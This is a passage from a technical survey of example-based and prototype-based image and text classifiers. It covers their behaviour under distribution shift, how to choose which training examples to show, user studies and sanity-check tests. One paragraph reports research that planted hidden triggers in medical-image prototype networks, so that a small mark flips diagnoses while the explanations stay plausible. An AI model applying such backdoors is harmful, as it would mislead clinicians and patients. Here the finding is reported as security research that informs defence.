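where $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails and $\sigma$ describes the noise in the labels. With $\sigma = 1/2$, a standard choice for values between 0 and 1, and $\delta$ at 5%, a total weight of 1,000 gives a margin of 0.08 and a total weight of 100 gives 0.23. The total weight of 1.9 in the five-example case gives a margin above 1, which says nothing about the probability.

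Like credibility, this bound shows that the total weight determines how far a user can trust the normalised probability. It also assumes that examples are drawn independently from one source. With a learned encoder, the builder would need examples that the encoder did not train on, because training has already moved the embeddings of the training examples to suit their labels.

### Accuracy under distribution shift

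Under distribution shift, the data a system receives in use differ systematically from its training data. Detecting such inputs and classifying them correctly are different abilities, and the experiments above measured only detection. A letter or a forest type missing from the training data has no correct label among the known classes, so nobody can measure accuracy on it. Rotated digits have correct labels, but Papernot and McDaniel compared the credibility of the predictions rather than the classifiers' accuracy.

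The effect of a shift depends on where the encoder puts the changed inputs.

| What has changed | Where the encoder puts the input | Credibility | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input belongs to a new class | Far from all training examples | Low | Wrong, but the user gets a warning |
| The input belongs to a new class | Among the examples of a known class | High | Wrong, without a warning |
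| A known class appears in new conditions | Far away, but nearest to its own class | Low | Right, in spite of the warning |
| A known class appears in new conditions | Among the examples of another class | High | Wrong, without a warning |

A new head can't correct the second and fourth cases, because the encoder has already mapped the input to the wrong place. So there is no general reason to expect a DWAC or a prototype network to be more accurate under distribution shift than a softmax classifier on a similar encoder.

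Shortcuts in the training data are a likely cause of the fourth case. Wallace and colleagues removed one word at a time from pairs of sentences and recorded how much the support from neighbouring examples fell. In one pair, the word "sleeping" accounted for nearly all the support for the label "contradiction". Earlier studies had shown that people who wrote contradictions for this dataset often used that word. A sentence from another source could contain "sleeping" without contradicting anything, and its neighbours would still share the wrong label.

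Backgrounds can have the same effect in photographs. Lin and Wright got their best accuracy on the birds, 82.0%, when they let prototypes respond partly to the background, and stricter limits lowered it. But the test photographs come from the same collection as the training photographs, and relying on the background could cause errors when a species appears in a different habitat.

The 2023 extension of the Nadaraya-Watson head to changing conditions addresses this problem directly, but any improvement would come from how the encoder learns, not from the weighted average alone.

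A practical advantage of a classifier that averages over stored examples is that a builder can add labelled examples from the new conditions without retraining. Suppose the builder adds an example of class B at a squared distance of 1 from the input that moved 3 units away. Its weight is 0.368, more than 1,500 times the combined weight of the five original examples, so P(B) rises from 0.26 to above 0.999, which corrects the prediction. A single mislabelled example would be enough to make the prediction wrong, so a builder should add several examples of each class and check their labels.

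The only way to know the accuracy under a particular shift is to label a sample of the new data and run both heads on it. With 300 labelled inputs and an accuracy of about 80%, the margin of error is roughly 5 percentage points. Comparing the heads only on the inputs where they disagree is more precise. If credibility is useful, the low-credibility predictions in the same sample should be wrong much more often than the rest.

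## Choosing which examples to show, and whether they help people

A DWAC trained on Fashion-MNIST averages across 54,000 training pictures to make a prediction, but users will look at only a handful. The builder therefore needs a rule for choosing which pictures to show and a way to test whether they help. Experiments with people suggest that examples users like are easier to find than examples that help them notice a wrong prediction.

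### Accuracy, faithfulness and brevity

Su and colleagues describe a trade-off that depends on how many training examples the model uses for a prediction and how many of them the user sees.

| Examples the model uses | Examples the user sees | What the builder gives up |
|---|---|---|
| All relevant ones | All of them | Brevity |
| All relevant ones | A few of them | Faithfulness |
| A few | The same few | Accuracy |

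If a DWAC displays only its four most heavily weighted pictures, the explanation is not fully faithful, because the other pictures also affect the prediction. A vote among the five nearest neighbours can be shown in full, though it should be less accurate. In the experiments of Su and colleagues, the nearest-neighbour wrapper never lowered accuracy by more than 0.8 percentage points. A nearest-neighbour vote is therefore probably the first method to try when an explanation must be both short and complete.

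If the system shows only some of the examples it used, Su and colleagues recommend the closest ones for nearest neighbours and the most central ones for a tree leaf or a cluster. Every input in a cluster therefore comes with the same few examples.

A shortened list can also contradict the prediction, as in the ToxiGen case where the vote was "benign" but the closest statement was toxic. Su and colleagues suggest showing the nearest examples whose majority agrees with the prediction. This avoids confusion but can hide a close vote, which a person checking the decision most needs to know about. The system should at least print the full vote count next to the examples.

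### When a short list settles the label

For a weighted average, there is an exact test of whether a list is long enough to determine the label. Sort the training examples by weight and go down the list. Let $L$ be the weight so far of the leading class, $S$ that of the runner-up, and $R$ the total weight of all the examples further down. The label is settled once

$$L - S > R$$

because the runner-up could not catch up even if every remaining example belonged to it.

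In the five-example case, A1 has a weight of 0.779 and the other four have a total of 1.128, so A1 alone does not determine the label. A1 and A2 together have 1.385, against 0.522 for the remaining three, which is enough to make the label A. P(A) must be at least 1.385 / 1.907 = 0.726, whatever the labels of the other three, and its actual value is 0.736.

Real models rarely meet the test with so few examples. Card and colleagues found that most test inputs needed a substantial proportion of the nearest training examples. If all the examples on the list have the same label, $S$ is zero and the list must hold more than half of the total weight, which can take many examples even when the prediction is clear. If a picture of a shirt is equally close to all of the roughly 5,400 shirts in the training set and far from everything else, the list needs about 2,700 shirts. An encoder that packs each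 class tightly makes the list longer, because no example has much more weight than the others.

Distant examples have a similar effect. With the 100 extra class B examples from the earlier case, the list would have to include about 80 of the 105 examples to settle the label as B.

The test is strict because it uses the worst case for examples the user hasn't seen, but the system has their labels. The system could show A1 and A2 and add that the other three examples contribute 0.018 to A and 0.503 to B. This takes one extra line and accounts for the whole probability. The user still can't inspect the other three examples, but knows how much of the prediction depends on them.

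### How often a few examples give the same label

Card and colleagues used a looser test, measuring how often a prediction from the top $k$ examples alone matched the full model's label.

| Dataset | $k=1$ | $k=5$ | $k=10$ | $k=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 96% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 95% | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Amazon | 78% | 87% | 90% | 94% |
| Stack Overflow | 81% | 84% | 85% | 89% |
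| Covertype | 76% | 77% | 77% | 83% |

On Fashion-MNIST, ten training images summarize the model's prediction well. On Covertype, the top ten examples indicate a different label from the full model's for 23% of inputs, and showing ten examples instead of one improves agreement by only one percentage point. A list that improved agreement much further would be far too long to read.

These figures are averages, but a system can run the same check on each input at prediction time. If the displayed examples would give a different label, the interface can flag the mismatch or switch to the summary by class. The check compares only labels, not probabilities, and Card and colleagues don't expect a small set of neighbours to give well-calibrated probabilities.

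Prototype networks have the same problem. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) kept only the most active prototypes for each bird photograph and recorded how often the decision stayed the same. ProtoPNet needed relatively few of its 2,000 prototypes. ProtoPool had only 202, but keeping the top ten preserved just 12% of its decisions, and keeping the top 100 preserved 39%. Its decisions depended on a large part of these shared prototypes, so showing users only ten would mislead them most of the time.

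### Training a model to need fewer examples

The builder can also make brevity part of the training objective. Iwata and Yoshikawa (2021), in *Training Deep Models to Be Explained with Fewer Examples*, train two heads on one encoder $f$. The first is an ordinary linear layer with a softmax, which makes the prediction. The second computes its class probabilities from training examples:

$$h(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\sum_n \alpha_n\, f(x_n)^\top f(x)\right)$$

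The dot product measures the similarity between the input and training example $n$. The vector $\alpha_n$ contains one number per class, which determines how much that similarity raises or lowers the class's score. An example whose numbers are all zero contributes nothing to the explanation.

The loss has three terms: the ordinary prediction loss, the disagreement between the two heads, and a penalty on the number of non-zero entries in the $\alpha_n$. Gradient methods can't reduce a plain count, because it changes in jumps. Iwata and Yoshikawa therefore multiply each entry by a gate that is partly random:

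$$z = \max(0, \min(1, \mu + \epsilon))$$

Here $\mu$ is a learned number and $\epsilon$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The penalty adds up the gates' probabilities of being open, which change smoothly with $\mu$. For example, lowering $\mu$ from 0.5 to −0.5 reduces a gate's probability of being open from 84% to 16%.

They compared this with two simpler approaches. The first trained an ordinary network and then fitted the example-based head to it. Accuracy was high, but with few examples the example-based head often gave a different label from the network. The second used the example-based head itself to predict, which made disagreement impossible but gave low accuracy. Training both heads together gave accuracy close to the ordinary network's, and the heads agreed much more often than in the first approach.

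The evidence comes from four small datasets. The largest has 2,310 examples, and training on it took more than five hours. The method learns a separate number for every pair of training example and class, so it may be hard to use on large datasets.

Iwata and Yoshikawa call an explanation faithful if both heads choose the same label. This is a weaker requirement than reporting what the model computed, because the label still comes from the ordinary head, as in SelfExplain. The system can at least compare the two labels for each input and withhold the explanation when they differ.

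### Showing examples that count against the prediction

The most influential examples for a prediction are often near-copies of one another. *AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a spam filter. The four training messages that most influenced its prediction for one text were all similar spam. The user learns that similar messages were spam, but not how the model separates spam from ordinary messages.

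AIDE works on an ordinary trained model and estimates the influence of each training example with influence functions. It then sorts the influential examples into four groups:

| | Same label as the prediction | Different label |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the prediction | Similar cases with the same outcome | Cases the input would have to resemble to get the other outcome |
| Opposes the prediction | Typical cases of the predicted class that the input doesn't resemble | Similar cases with the other outcome |

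The system picks a few examples from each group, choosing ones that have a strong influence, resemble the input and differ from one another. It shows the two supporting groups if the user considers the prediction correct, similar cases with each outcome if the input is ambiguous, and all four groups if the prediction is wrong.

In one of the wrong predictions, the model labelled a photograph of a fish as a dog. People appeared in all the supporting dog pictures and in the opposing fish pictures, but not in the fish pictures that supported the prediction by contrast. Nematov and colleagues inferred that the model treated people as a sign of a dog, and they found other misclassified fish photographs with people in them. This would have been harder to see from a list of only the most influential dog pictures.

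The scheme suits a developer who already knows the right answer. Someone checking a live decision doesn't know whether it is correct, so they can't tell the system which groups to show. Showing similar cases with each outcome seems the best default, because it doesn't assume an answer.

This is easy to do in a DWAC. All its weights are positive, so an example can only raise the probability of its own class, and no groups of examples work by contrast. The system can show the highest-weighted examples of the predicted class beside those of the runner-up. In the five-example case, it would show A1 and A2, with weights of 0.779 and 0.607, beside B1 and B2, with weights of 0.368 and 0.135. It also needs to show the weights, because displaying equal numbers of examples from each class can make a one-sided prediction look close.

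### Experiments with people

People can like an explanation that doesn't help them, so it matters what a study measures. Some studies measure whether people like an explanation, others whether they can predict the model's answer from it, and others whether they notice when the answer is wrong. The largest study, *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), tested prototypes and heatmaps with 950 online workers.

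| Study | Participants | Task | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and colleagues | Three annotators for questions, two for commands to a robot | Accept or reject a prediction after reading its explanation | Three explanation templates |
| Das and colleagues | Online workers, who gave 540 responses | Recognise propaganda, and predict the model's answer | No examples, or random examples |
| Kim and colleagues | 950 online workers, 50 per study | Judge one prediction, or pick the right one out of four | Chance, and other kinds of explanation |
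| Davoodi and colleagues | Online workers | Rate prototypes, and predict the model's answer | Several prototype networks |
| Nematov and colleagues | 33 volunteers | Rate the explanations | None |

### Whether people like the explanations

The volunteers in the AIDE study were mostly positive, and all of them agreed that contrasting examples improved their understanding. For the correct prediction, 88% of those with advanced knowledge of machine learning and 87% of the others said that the explanation helped them understand it. For the wrong prediction, only 67% of the less experienced group said so. Nematov and colleagues deliberately left out rival methods because participants might have guessed which answer the researchers wanted. The study therefore shows that people liked AIDE, but it does not show whether they preferred it to a plain list of neighbours or whether it helped them find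 errors.

People may approve of a network's prototypes and still reject the comparisons it makes with them, so their approval is poor evidence that the explanations will make sense. Davoodi and colleagues asked workers whether the marked part of a training picture was a good reason for naming the object. The workers accepted 65.5% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 95.2% of those from TesNet, a variant that makes the prototypes of each class more distinct. But when workers saw the most important prototypes for a prediction beside the matching regions of the new picture, they found them similar in only 40.4% of cases for ProtoPNet and 43.0% for TesNet.

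Kim and colleagues found a similar gap. They also tested ProtoTree, a network that classifies a picture through a series of yes/no decisions about whether a prototype is present. The correlation between people's similarity ratings and the network's scores was 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For ProtoPNet, they found no significant relationship either.

Their participants still valued explanations. On average, they would choose a model without explanations over one with them only if it was at least 6.2% more accurate in a low-risk use, such as identifying birds, or 10.9% more accurate in a high-risk use, such as driving. They rated their own understanding at 3.8 out of 5 after the task but lowered this to 3.5 when they learned how well they had done, so asking people whether they understand a model is evidently a poor substitute for testing them.

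### Whether people can predict the model's answer

Davoodi and colleagues showed workers the ten most active prototypes for a picture, with their class numbers and relative strengths, and asked which class the model had chosen. The workers were right 96.0% of the time for ProtoPNet, 92.9% for TesNet and 48.8% for ProtoPool.

These scores probably overstate how much the pictures explain. The instructions told workers to look at the class numbers, and anyone who noticed that seven of the ten prototypes had the same number could answer without looking at a bird. The researchers also included only pictures for which the top ten prototypes alone gave the same decision as the full set. ProtoPool's 48.8% therefore comes from the small share of its decisions that ten prototypes can explain. The experiment shows that people understand how ProtoPNet adds up its evidence, but it doesn't show that they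 understand why the network found two patches similar.

Participants had a harder task in the propaganda study by Das and colleagues. They saw the training sentences nearest to the five most influential prototypes and predicted the model's answer on a five-point scale from "definitely" to "definitely not" that included "no idea". They were right 50% of the time, compared with 43.3% for people who saw five random training sentences.

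The difference seems to come entirely from people being more willing to answer when they saw the model's examples. They responded "no idea" 8% of the time with those examples, compared with 23.3% with random sentences. When they did answer, they were right 54% of the time with the model's examples and 56% with random sentences.

### Whether people catch the model's errors

The best results come from the audit of the KDA, the landmark-based text model. Croce and colleagues gave annotators explanations for equal numbers of right and wrong predictions. The annotators rated each explanation from "very good" to "incoherent", and a rating of "good" or better counted as accepting the prediction.

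| Template | Correct judgements: questions | Correct judgements: commands to a robot |
|---|---|---|
| One landmark | 89.3% | 91.6% |
| Two landmarks | 84.7% | 93.4% |
| One for the class and one against another class | 86.3% | 88.4% |

Accepting everything would have scored 50%. But the study had no group that saw only the input and the predicted class, and the tasks are easy for people, so the annotators might have done as well without explanations. For example, people can easily tell that the question about Mexican pesos doesn't ask for a description, whatever landmark the system cites. Each task also had only two or three annotators, and most annotators had training in language processing. The differences between the templates are small, and the best template for questions was not the best for commands, so the study gives no clear reason to show more than one landmark.

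Kim and colleagues used photographs of bird species and hid the class names, which made it much harder for participants to rely on what they already knew. In one task, participants used an explanation to judge whether the prediction was right. In another, they saw explanations for four possible classes and tried to choose the right one, so guessing would score 25%. For comparison, the study included GradCAM, a method that marks the important regions of a picture with a heatmap.

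| Explanation | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Right class chosen out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |

Participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. They accepted fewer of them with ProtoPNet than with the heatmap, but if half of ProtoPNet's predictions were wrong, people with these acceptance rates would judge only about 60% of all its predictions correctly. With ProtoTree, participants did not do statistically significantly better than chance, although they answered 86.5% of practice questions about a simple decision tree correctly.

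The figures in the last column are less informative about errors, because they cover only photographs that the model classified correctly. Participants may just have recognised which class the model favoured. When Kim and colleagues repeated the task with GradCAM on photographs the model misclassified, the score fell from 71.2% to 26.4%.

Davoodi and colleagues criticise this study for hiding the prototypes' activation scores and for using ProtoPNet's rectangular boxes, which can cover much more than the region that mattered. They also doubt that people who don't know birds can use class labels to judge prototypes. These objections are reasonable, and a better display might improve the results. Their own experiment doesn't show whether it would, because they tested whether people could predict the model's output, not whether people could tell when the model was wrong.

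Das and colleagues ran a test closer to practical use, measuring whether people recognise propaganda better with help. Participants judged 20 sentences, knowing that the model was wrong about half of them. They were right 59% of the time without help and 44% of the time when shown five random training sentences, so irrelevant examples can make people less accurate.

| What participants saw | Correct when the model was wrong | Correct when the model was right |
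|---|---|---|
| The model's examples | 38% | Above 59% |
| The model's examples and its prediction | 26% | 84% |

The examples made people more likely to choose the model's answer, whether or not it was right, even though people had been warned. Difficulty may explain part of the drop, since sentences that mislead the model may also be harder for people, and the 59% covers all 20 sentences, not only those.

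By these figures, people shown both the examples and the prediction would judge better than they do unaided only if the model were right more than about 57% of the time. Above about 62%, they would do better to copy the model's answer than to weigh the evidence themselves. Das and colleagues conclude that the value of the explanations depends on the model's accuracy. This is a serious limitation, because people most need to check a model when it might be wrong.

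Nearest-neighbour photographs have a somewhat better record. In 2021, Giang Nguyen, Daeyoung Kim and Anh Nguyen asked people to accept or reject an image classifier's labels, and found that heatmaps were no more effective than showing the nearest training pictures. In 2022, Mohammad Reza Taesiri, Giang Nguyen and Anh Nguyen compared plain neighbours with neighbours on which the system had marked the matching regions, and found that people rejected wrong predictions more accurately with the marked pictures. This suggests that a system should show which regions match as well as the pictures themselves. The study also found that people and a classifier could together be more accurate than either alone.

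### Testing a new system on its users

These results may not carry over to the other designs. Card and colleagues left a user study of the DWAC for future work. Su and colleagues haven't tested wrapper boxes on users either. They write that earlier research has consistently confirmed the value of explanations by example, but this overstates the evidence, because people in these experiments often accepted wrong predictions.

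A builder can run a useful trial fairly cheaply. Kim and colleagues paid $70 for one study with 50 participants. One group should see only the input and the prediction, and another should also see the training examples. Without the first group, the builder can't tell what the examples add. Both groups should see plenty of wrong predictions, and the builder should report separately how many right predictions people accept and how many wrong ones they reject. Otherwise, an explanation that makes people accept every prediction will look good whenever the model is usually right.

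The trial also has to be large enough. Each group would need to judge about 350 wrong predictions for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% in the share that people reject. The number would be higher if each person judged several. Participants should be people who would use the system, because a doctor or a bird expert may notice differences between two pictures that an online worker would miss.

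## Testing whether the reported similarity can be relied on

In the bird study by Kim and colleagues, people's similarity ratings were almost unrelated to the network's scores. The scores were faithful, but people can misread a faithful score. They may assume that two pictures are close because they look alike, that the marked patch produced the score, that the top examples stand out from the rest of their class, or that the examples shown are enough to determine the label. A builder can test each of these assumptions.

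### Looking alike to people and to the network

*This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi et al., 2021) argues that people can interpret a ProtoPNet only if patches that the network scores as similar also look similar to a person, and vice versa. The paper tests both directions on photographs of birds.

The first test altered correctly classified photographs, too slightly for people to notice, to make a prototype match a different part of the picture. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head matched the head in the original picture but the stomach in the altered one, with a higher score, and the predicted species was still right. The test used the five most active prototypes in each of 200 photographs. The match moved for at least one of the five in 99.5% of the photographs with a ResNet-18 encoder and in 93.0% with a ResNet-34.

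Training the network on deliberately altered pictures reduced these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but accuracy fell from 75.8% to 56.3% with the smaller encoder and from 79.6% to 58.8% with the larger one. Few builders would accept that loss. Pictures aren't altered in this way by accident, so the second test matters more to most users.

In one test, Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 bird species, as might happen if the pictures came from two sources. Compression leaves traces that people hardly notice. The ResNet-18 version of the classifier was right on 80.2% of test photographs compressed in the same way, but on only 44.8% of the originals. The network had apparently used the traces to narrow its choice to one half of the species. The explanations didn't reveal this, because they showed pairs of bird parts that did look alike. When the researchers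 removed the compression from a test picture, its similarity scores dropped sharply, although it looked the same.

The repair was to compress a random half of the training pictures, regardless of species. Accuracy on the originals was then 76.3%, about the same as for a network trained without any compression, and the scores changed much less between the two versions of a picture. With each of Hoffmann and colleagues' three encoders, the repair lowered accuracy on the original photographs by at most two percentage points, although they write that countermeasures reduce accuracy. Anyone building a classifier can run the same test with any change that shouldn't matter, such as a different camera or lighting. The test is also necessary for a DWAC, because its encoder can pick up the same traces.

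### Bird species explained by cars

In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) trained ProtoViT, a prototype network with a vision transformer as its encoder, to recognise 200 bird species. They then replaced its prototypes with patches of other photographs and adjusted the network to the new prototypes.

| Encoder | Accuracy with the original prototypes | With birds of other species | With cars |
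|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

In one explanation, the strongest evidence that a bird was a least auklet was a similarity score of 3.23 out of 4 between its eye and a car's headlight.

If a bird classifier uses parts of car photos as prototypes, the similarity it reports between a bird and a headlight is still faithful, because the prototype is the headlight's embedding. The classifier can probably still identify birds accurately because its final layer only needs prototypes whose similarity scores differ between kinds of bird, just as you can locate a town by its distances to a few other places, whatever those places are. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that the prototypes are meaningful.

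Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable". This conclusion goes further than their experiment, which shows that a network can work with meaningless prototypes, but not that ordinary training produces them. Anyone would notice a prototype showing a car, but one showing a bird of another species is more worrying because it would look plausible to most users.

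They also planted hidden triggers in PIP-Net models that classify medical images. A small mark in the picture can change the diagnosis while the explanation points to other, plausible regions. In one version of the attack, they trained the models to give the same explanation with the mark as without it. On photographs of skin lesions, the mark then changed 91.0% of the predictions of the most easily attacked model, and accuracy on unmarked pictures fell by only 0.1 percentage points. Some explanations still highlighted the mark. A hospital that gets such a model from someone else can't rule out tampering by inspecting its prototypes, because none of the pictures that illustrate them contains the mark.

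For uses where security matters, Baniecki and Biecek suggest concept bottleneck models instead. These first predict features that people have named, such as the colour of a wing, and then predict the class from those features. An attacker can't replace a named feature with an image patch of a car. But these models usually need labelled features, and they don't point to training examples. Baniecki and Biecek also knew of no study that had tried to plant a trigger in one.

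### Whether the marked patch produced the score

The box that ProtoPNet draws around a matching patch can leave out pixels that affected the similarity score. One way to check the patch is to delete it and see whether the score falls.

In *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) tested ProtoPNet and ProtoTree by deleting up to 2% of the picture, starting with the most strongly marked pixels, and measuring how much of the similarity score remained. They compared the standard display with two methods that take the encoder into account. SmoothGrad measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel, averaged over several noisy copies of the picture. Prototype relevance propagation (PRP) divides the score among the pixels using a version of layer-wise relevance propagation. The table gives the average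 share of the score that remained for patches of test pictures, so lower is better.

| Network and data | Standard display | SmoothGrad | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree, birds | 95% | 82% | 65% |
| ProtoTree, cars | 91% | 84% | 71% |
| ProtoPNet, cropped birds | 71% | 66% | 61% |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 88% | 71% | 68% |

In ProtoTree, the pixels marked by the standard display barely affected the score. The methods differ less on the cropped bird images, probably because the bird fills most of the picture, so even a badly placed patch is likely to land on it.

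A misplaced patch can make a sound model look biased. The standard display placed 51.9% of the patches that ProtoTree matched in bird photographs on the background, while PRP placed only 0.5% there. A builder who trusted the standard display might have removed good prototypes. But the bias is sometimes real. For a ProtoPNet with a VGG-19 encoder, using PRP only reduced the share from 23.3% to 16.6%.

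The opposite check leaves the pixels inside the marked box alone and changes those outside it. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) did this in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, choosing changes that would lower the score of the most active prototype. If the score depended only on the pixels inside the box, it would stay the same. For ProtoPNet on bird images, it fell by 23.7% on average.

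One attempted repair, masking, covers random rectangles in half of the training pictures with grey or noise. A second adds a loss term. The network processes each training picture twice, once whole and once with everything outside the marked region blanked out, and the added term penalises any difference between the two sets of similarity scores.

| ProtoPNet trained with | Birds: fall in score | Birds: accuracy before and after the change | Cars: fall in score | Cars: accuracy before and after the change |
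|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither repair | 23.7% | 76.4%, 68.2% | 28.4% | 88.1%, 78.1% |
| Masking | 5.0% | 78.6%, 77.0% | 28.3% | 88.1%, 77.8% |
| Masking and the extra loss | 1.7% | 76.5%, 74.0% | 1.3% | 88.0%, 86.4% |

Masking alone removed most of the problem on the birds and raised accuracy. It did nothing on the cars, where only the extra loss helped. Masking adds almost no training time, while the extra loss adds about 40%, so it makes sense to try masking first and repeat the check.

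The network's design also affects how much the scores fall. TesNet's scores on the birds fell by only 3.4% without any repair, which Sacha and colleagues attribute to how it computes similarity. They chose the changes to do as much damage as possible, so ordinary differences in background should have a smaller effect than these figures suggest.

### Neighbours that are nearly interchangeable

An encoder can pack a class so tightly that its members all get about the same weight. Suppose every training shirt is within 0.1 of the centre of its class, and a new shirt is 0.05 from that centre. Every training shirt is then within 0.15 of the new one, so a DWAC gives each a weight between 0.978 and 1. The four shirts on display have weights close to 1, but so do thousands of others, so the user can learn little from these weights except that the picture is a shirt.

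Ordinary training pushes networks in this direction. In 2020, Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described neural collapse, in which the final embeddings of each class shrink towards a single point if training continues long after the network classifies every training example correctly. Neural collapse is most relevant to converted models. A DWAC may collapse less because its loss allows a class to form several clusters.

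The ranking can still be meaningful when the weights are nearly equal. In 2023, Yongyi Yang, Jacob Steinhardt and Wei Hu merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs and trained a network on the five new labels. The embeddings appeared to collapse, but a clustering algorithm recovered the original ten classes from the small differences that remained. The nearest examples may resemble the input more than the rest of the class does, even if their weights are barely higher. Neither study used a weighted-average head, so anyone building one would need to test this directly.

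One test needs data with two levels of labels, such as CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes in 20 groups of five. The builder trains the classifier to predict only the group, then counts how often an input's nearest training example within its group also belongs to its class. If the similarity measure didn't distinguish between classes in the same group, this would happen about 20% of the time.

A system can also print the median weight of the predicted class beside the weights of the examples it shows. If the top example has a weight of 0.99 and the median is 0.98, the user can see that the top example weighs hardly more than a typical example of that class. Choosing examples by similarity in an earlier layer might give more informative neighbours, but that ranking would no longer come from the prediction, and the display should make this clear.

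Prototypes can also duplicate each other. A user who sees five matches with nearly the same wing patch may count one piece of evidence five times. Lin and Wright measure this with a diversity score from 0 to 1, which falls when prototypes for the same body part overlap or when a few parts account for most of the prototypes. ProtoPNet scored 0.152 on the bird images. Their network scored 0.277, rising to 0.427 when they also penalised responses to the background.

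Even without duplicates, several different sets of prototypes may represent a class equally well. *Uncertainty-Aware Explanations Through Probabilistic Self-Explainable Neural Networks* (Vadillo, Santana and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes a network that learns a probability distribution over prototypes for each class. The network draws many sets of prototypes, computes the input's distances to each set, and averages the predictions. If the distances to two classes overlap heavily across the draws, it is unclear which prototypes represent the input best. If the input is far from every class compared with the training data, no prototype represents it well. The paper reports competitive accuracy and more robust explanations than with fixed prototypes. But users see pictures that a decoder produces from the sampled prototypes, not training examples.

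### Whether the examples shown fix the prediction

Two inputs can have the same explanation and still get different labels. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a network with five prototypes that distinguishes two species of penguin.

| Prototype | Similarity to the picture | Weight for "emperor" | Weight for "royal" |
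|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back and white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal's beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| Total score | | 47 | 115 |

The network predicts a royal penguin. If the system shows only the most active prototype, the user learns that the similarity to a royal's beak is 8 and can infer that no other similarity is higher. But a picture with similarities of 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2 would get the same explanation, even though it scores higher for "emperor" (137) than for "royal" (115).

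An abductive latent explanation is a set of facts about an input's embedding that guarantees the label, meaning that every input for which the same facts hold gets the same prediction. In this example, adding the second most active prototype is enough. That prototype is the emperor's neck patch, and its low similarity of 3 helps because the remaining three similarities must then be between 0 and 3. In the worst case for "royal", the emperor's beak and the belly have 3 and the crest has 0. The scores are then 95 for "royal" and 81 for "emperor", so the label is guaranteed to be "royal".

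To find such a list, the system adds prototypes in order of similarity until the label would stay the same even in the worst case. The exact test for weighted averages uses the same reasoning. Soria and colleagues also use a geometric method that lists pairs, each made up of an image region and a prototype. If a region is 0.2 from one prototype, and that prototype is 1.0 from another, the region must be between 0.8 and 1.2 from the second prototype, so the system may not need to list that second pair. Finally, the system removes every pair that isn't necessary for the guarantee.

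They applied the first method to ProtoPNets, with ten prototypes per class at the start of training, and counted the prototypes needed on average.

| Dataset | All predictions | Right predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car models | 25 | 12 | 141 |
| CIFAR-10 | 41 | 37 | 62 |
| Cat and dog breeds | 78 | 68 | 123 |
| Bird species | 239 | 217 | 352 |
| Flowers | 288 | 194 | 526 |
| CIFAR-100 | 897 | 868 | 941 |

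ProtoPNet normally shows about ten prototypes. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of its explanations are misleading, but averages can't establish this. Correct predictions on the car images needed 12 prototypes on average, so many may have needed ten or fewer.

The worst case may also be a combination of similarities that no real picture has. When Davoodi and colleagues dropped the less active prototypes, ProtoPNet still made most of the same decisions with relatively few prototypes left. Their test checks whether the displayed prototypes lead to the same label for the picture being classified. The stricter test matters more when someone has to defend a decision, because it checks whether those prototypes would rule out every other label for any picture that shares them.

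An unusually long list of prototypes is a reason to check the prediction. Wrong predictions needed more prototypes than correct ones in every row of the table, and more than ten times as many on the cars.

Other designs need far fewer prototypes. In *Beyond L2*, Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to networks that measure similarity in other ways. The table gives the average length of the shortest list they found.

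| Design | Bird species | Cat and dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 314 | 99 |
| ProtoPNet with Gaussian prototypes | 95 | 63 |
| ProtoPool | 67 | Training failed |
| TesNet | 58 | About 16 |
| PIP-Net | 18 | 30 |

PIP-Net has short lists because its final layer has no negative weights and most of its weights are zero. Listing the few prototypes that count towards the predicted class therefore gives that class's exact score. No similarity can exceed 1, which limits how much the unlisted prototypes could add to a rival class. List length varies a lot. On the birds, PIP-Net's lists have an average length of 18 with a standard deviation of 38. Length also varies between trained models of the same design, as the two ProtoPNet figures for birds show.

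For ProtoPNet, finding the list by order of similarity took about a second per bird photograph, which is fast enough to do for every prediction. One of the geometric methods took 41 minutes on average.

### A checklist of tests

1. Compress, blur or brighten some test inputs slightly. The label and the top examples should mostly stay the same.
2. Replace the prototypes with patches from unrelated data and refit the final layer. If accuracy barely falls, don't treat it as evidence that the original prototypes are meaningful.
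3. Delete the marked patch, which should lower the score sharply. Then restore it and change the rest of the picture, which should hardly affect the score.
4. Compare the weights of the displayed examples with the median weight of their class. If you have finer labels, check whether the nearest examples share them more often than chance.
5. For each prediction, count how many examples it takes to settle the label, and show this number beside the examples.

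## Built-in explanations compared with tracing training data afterwards

When a network passes every test on that checklist, the weight it gives a training example shows how much a prediction used that example. The weight doesn't show how the prediction would differ if the example had never been in the training set, because the example also helped to train the encoder. Training data attribution tries to estimate that difference, mostly for ordinary networks, but many of its methods measure a narrower, local effect.

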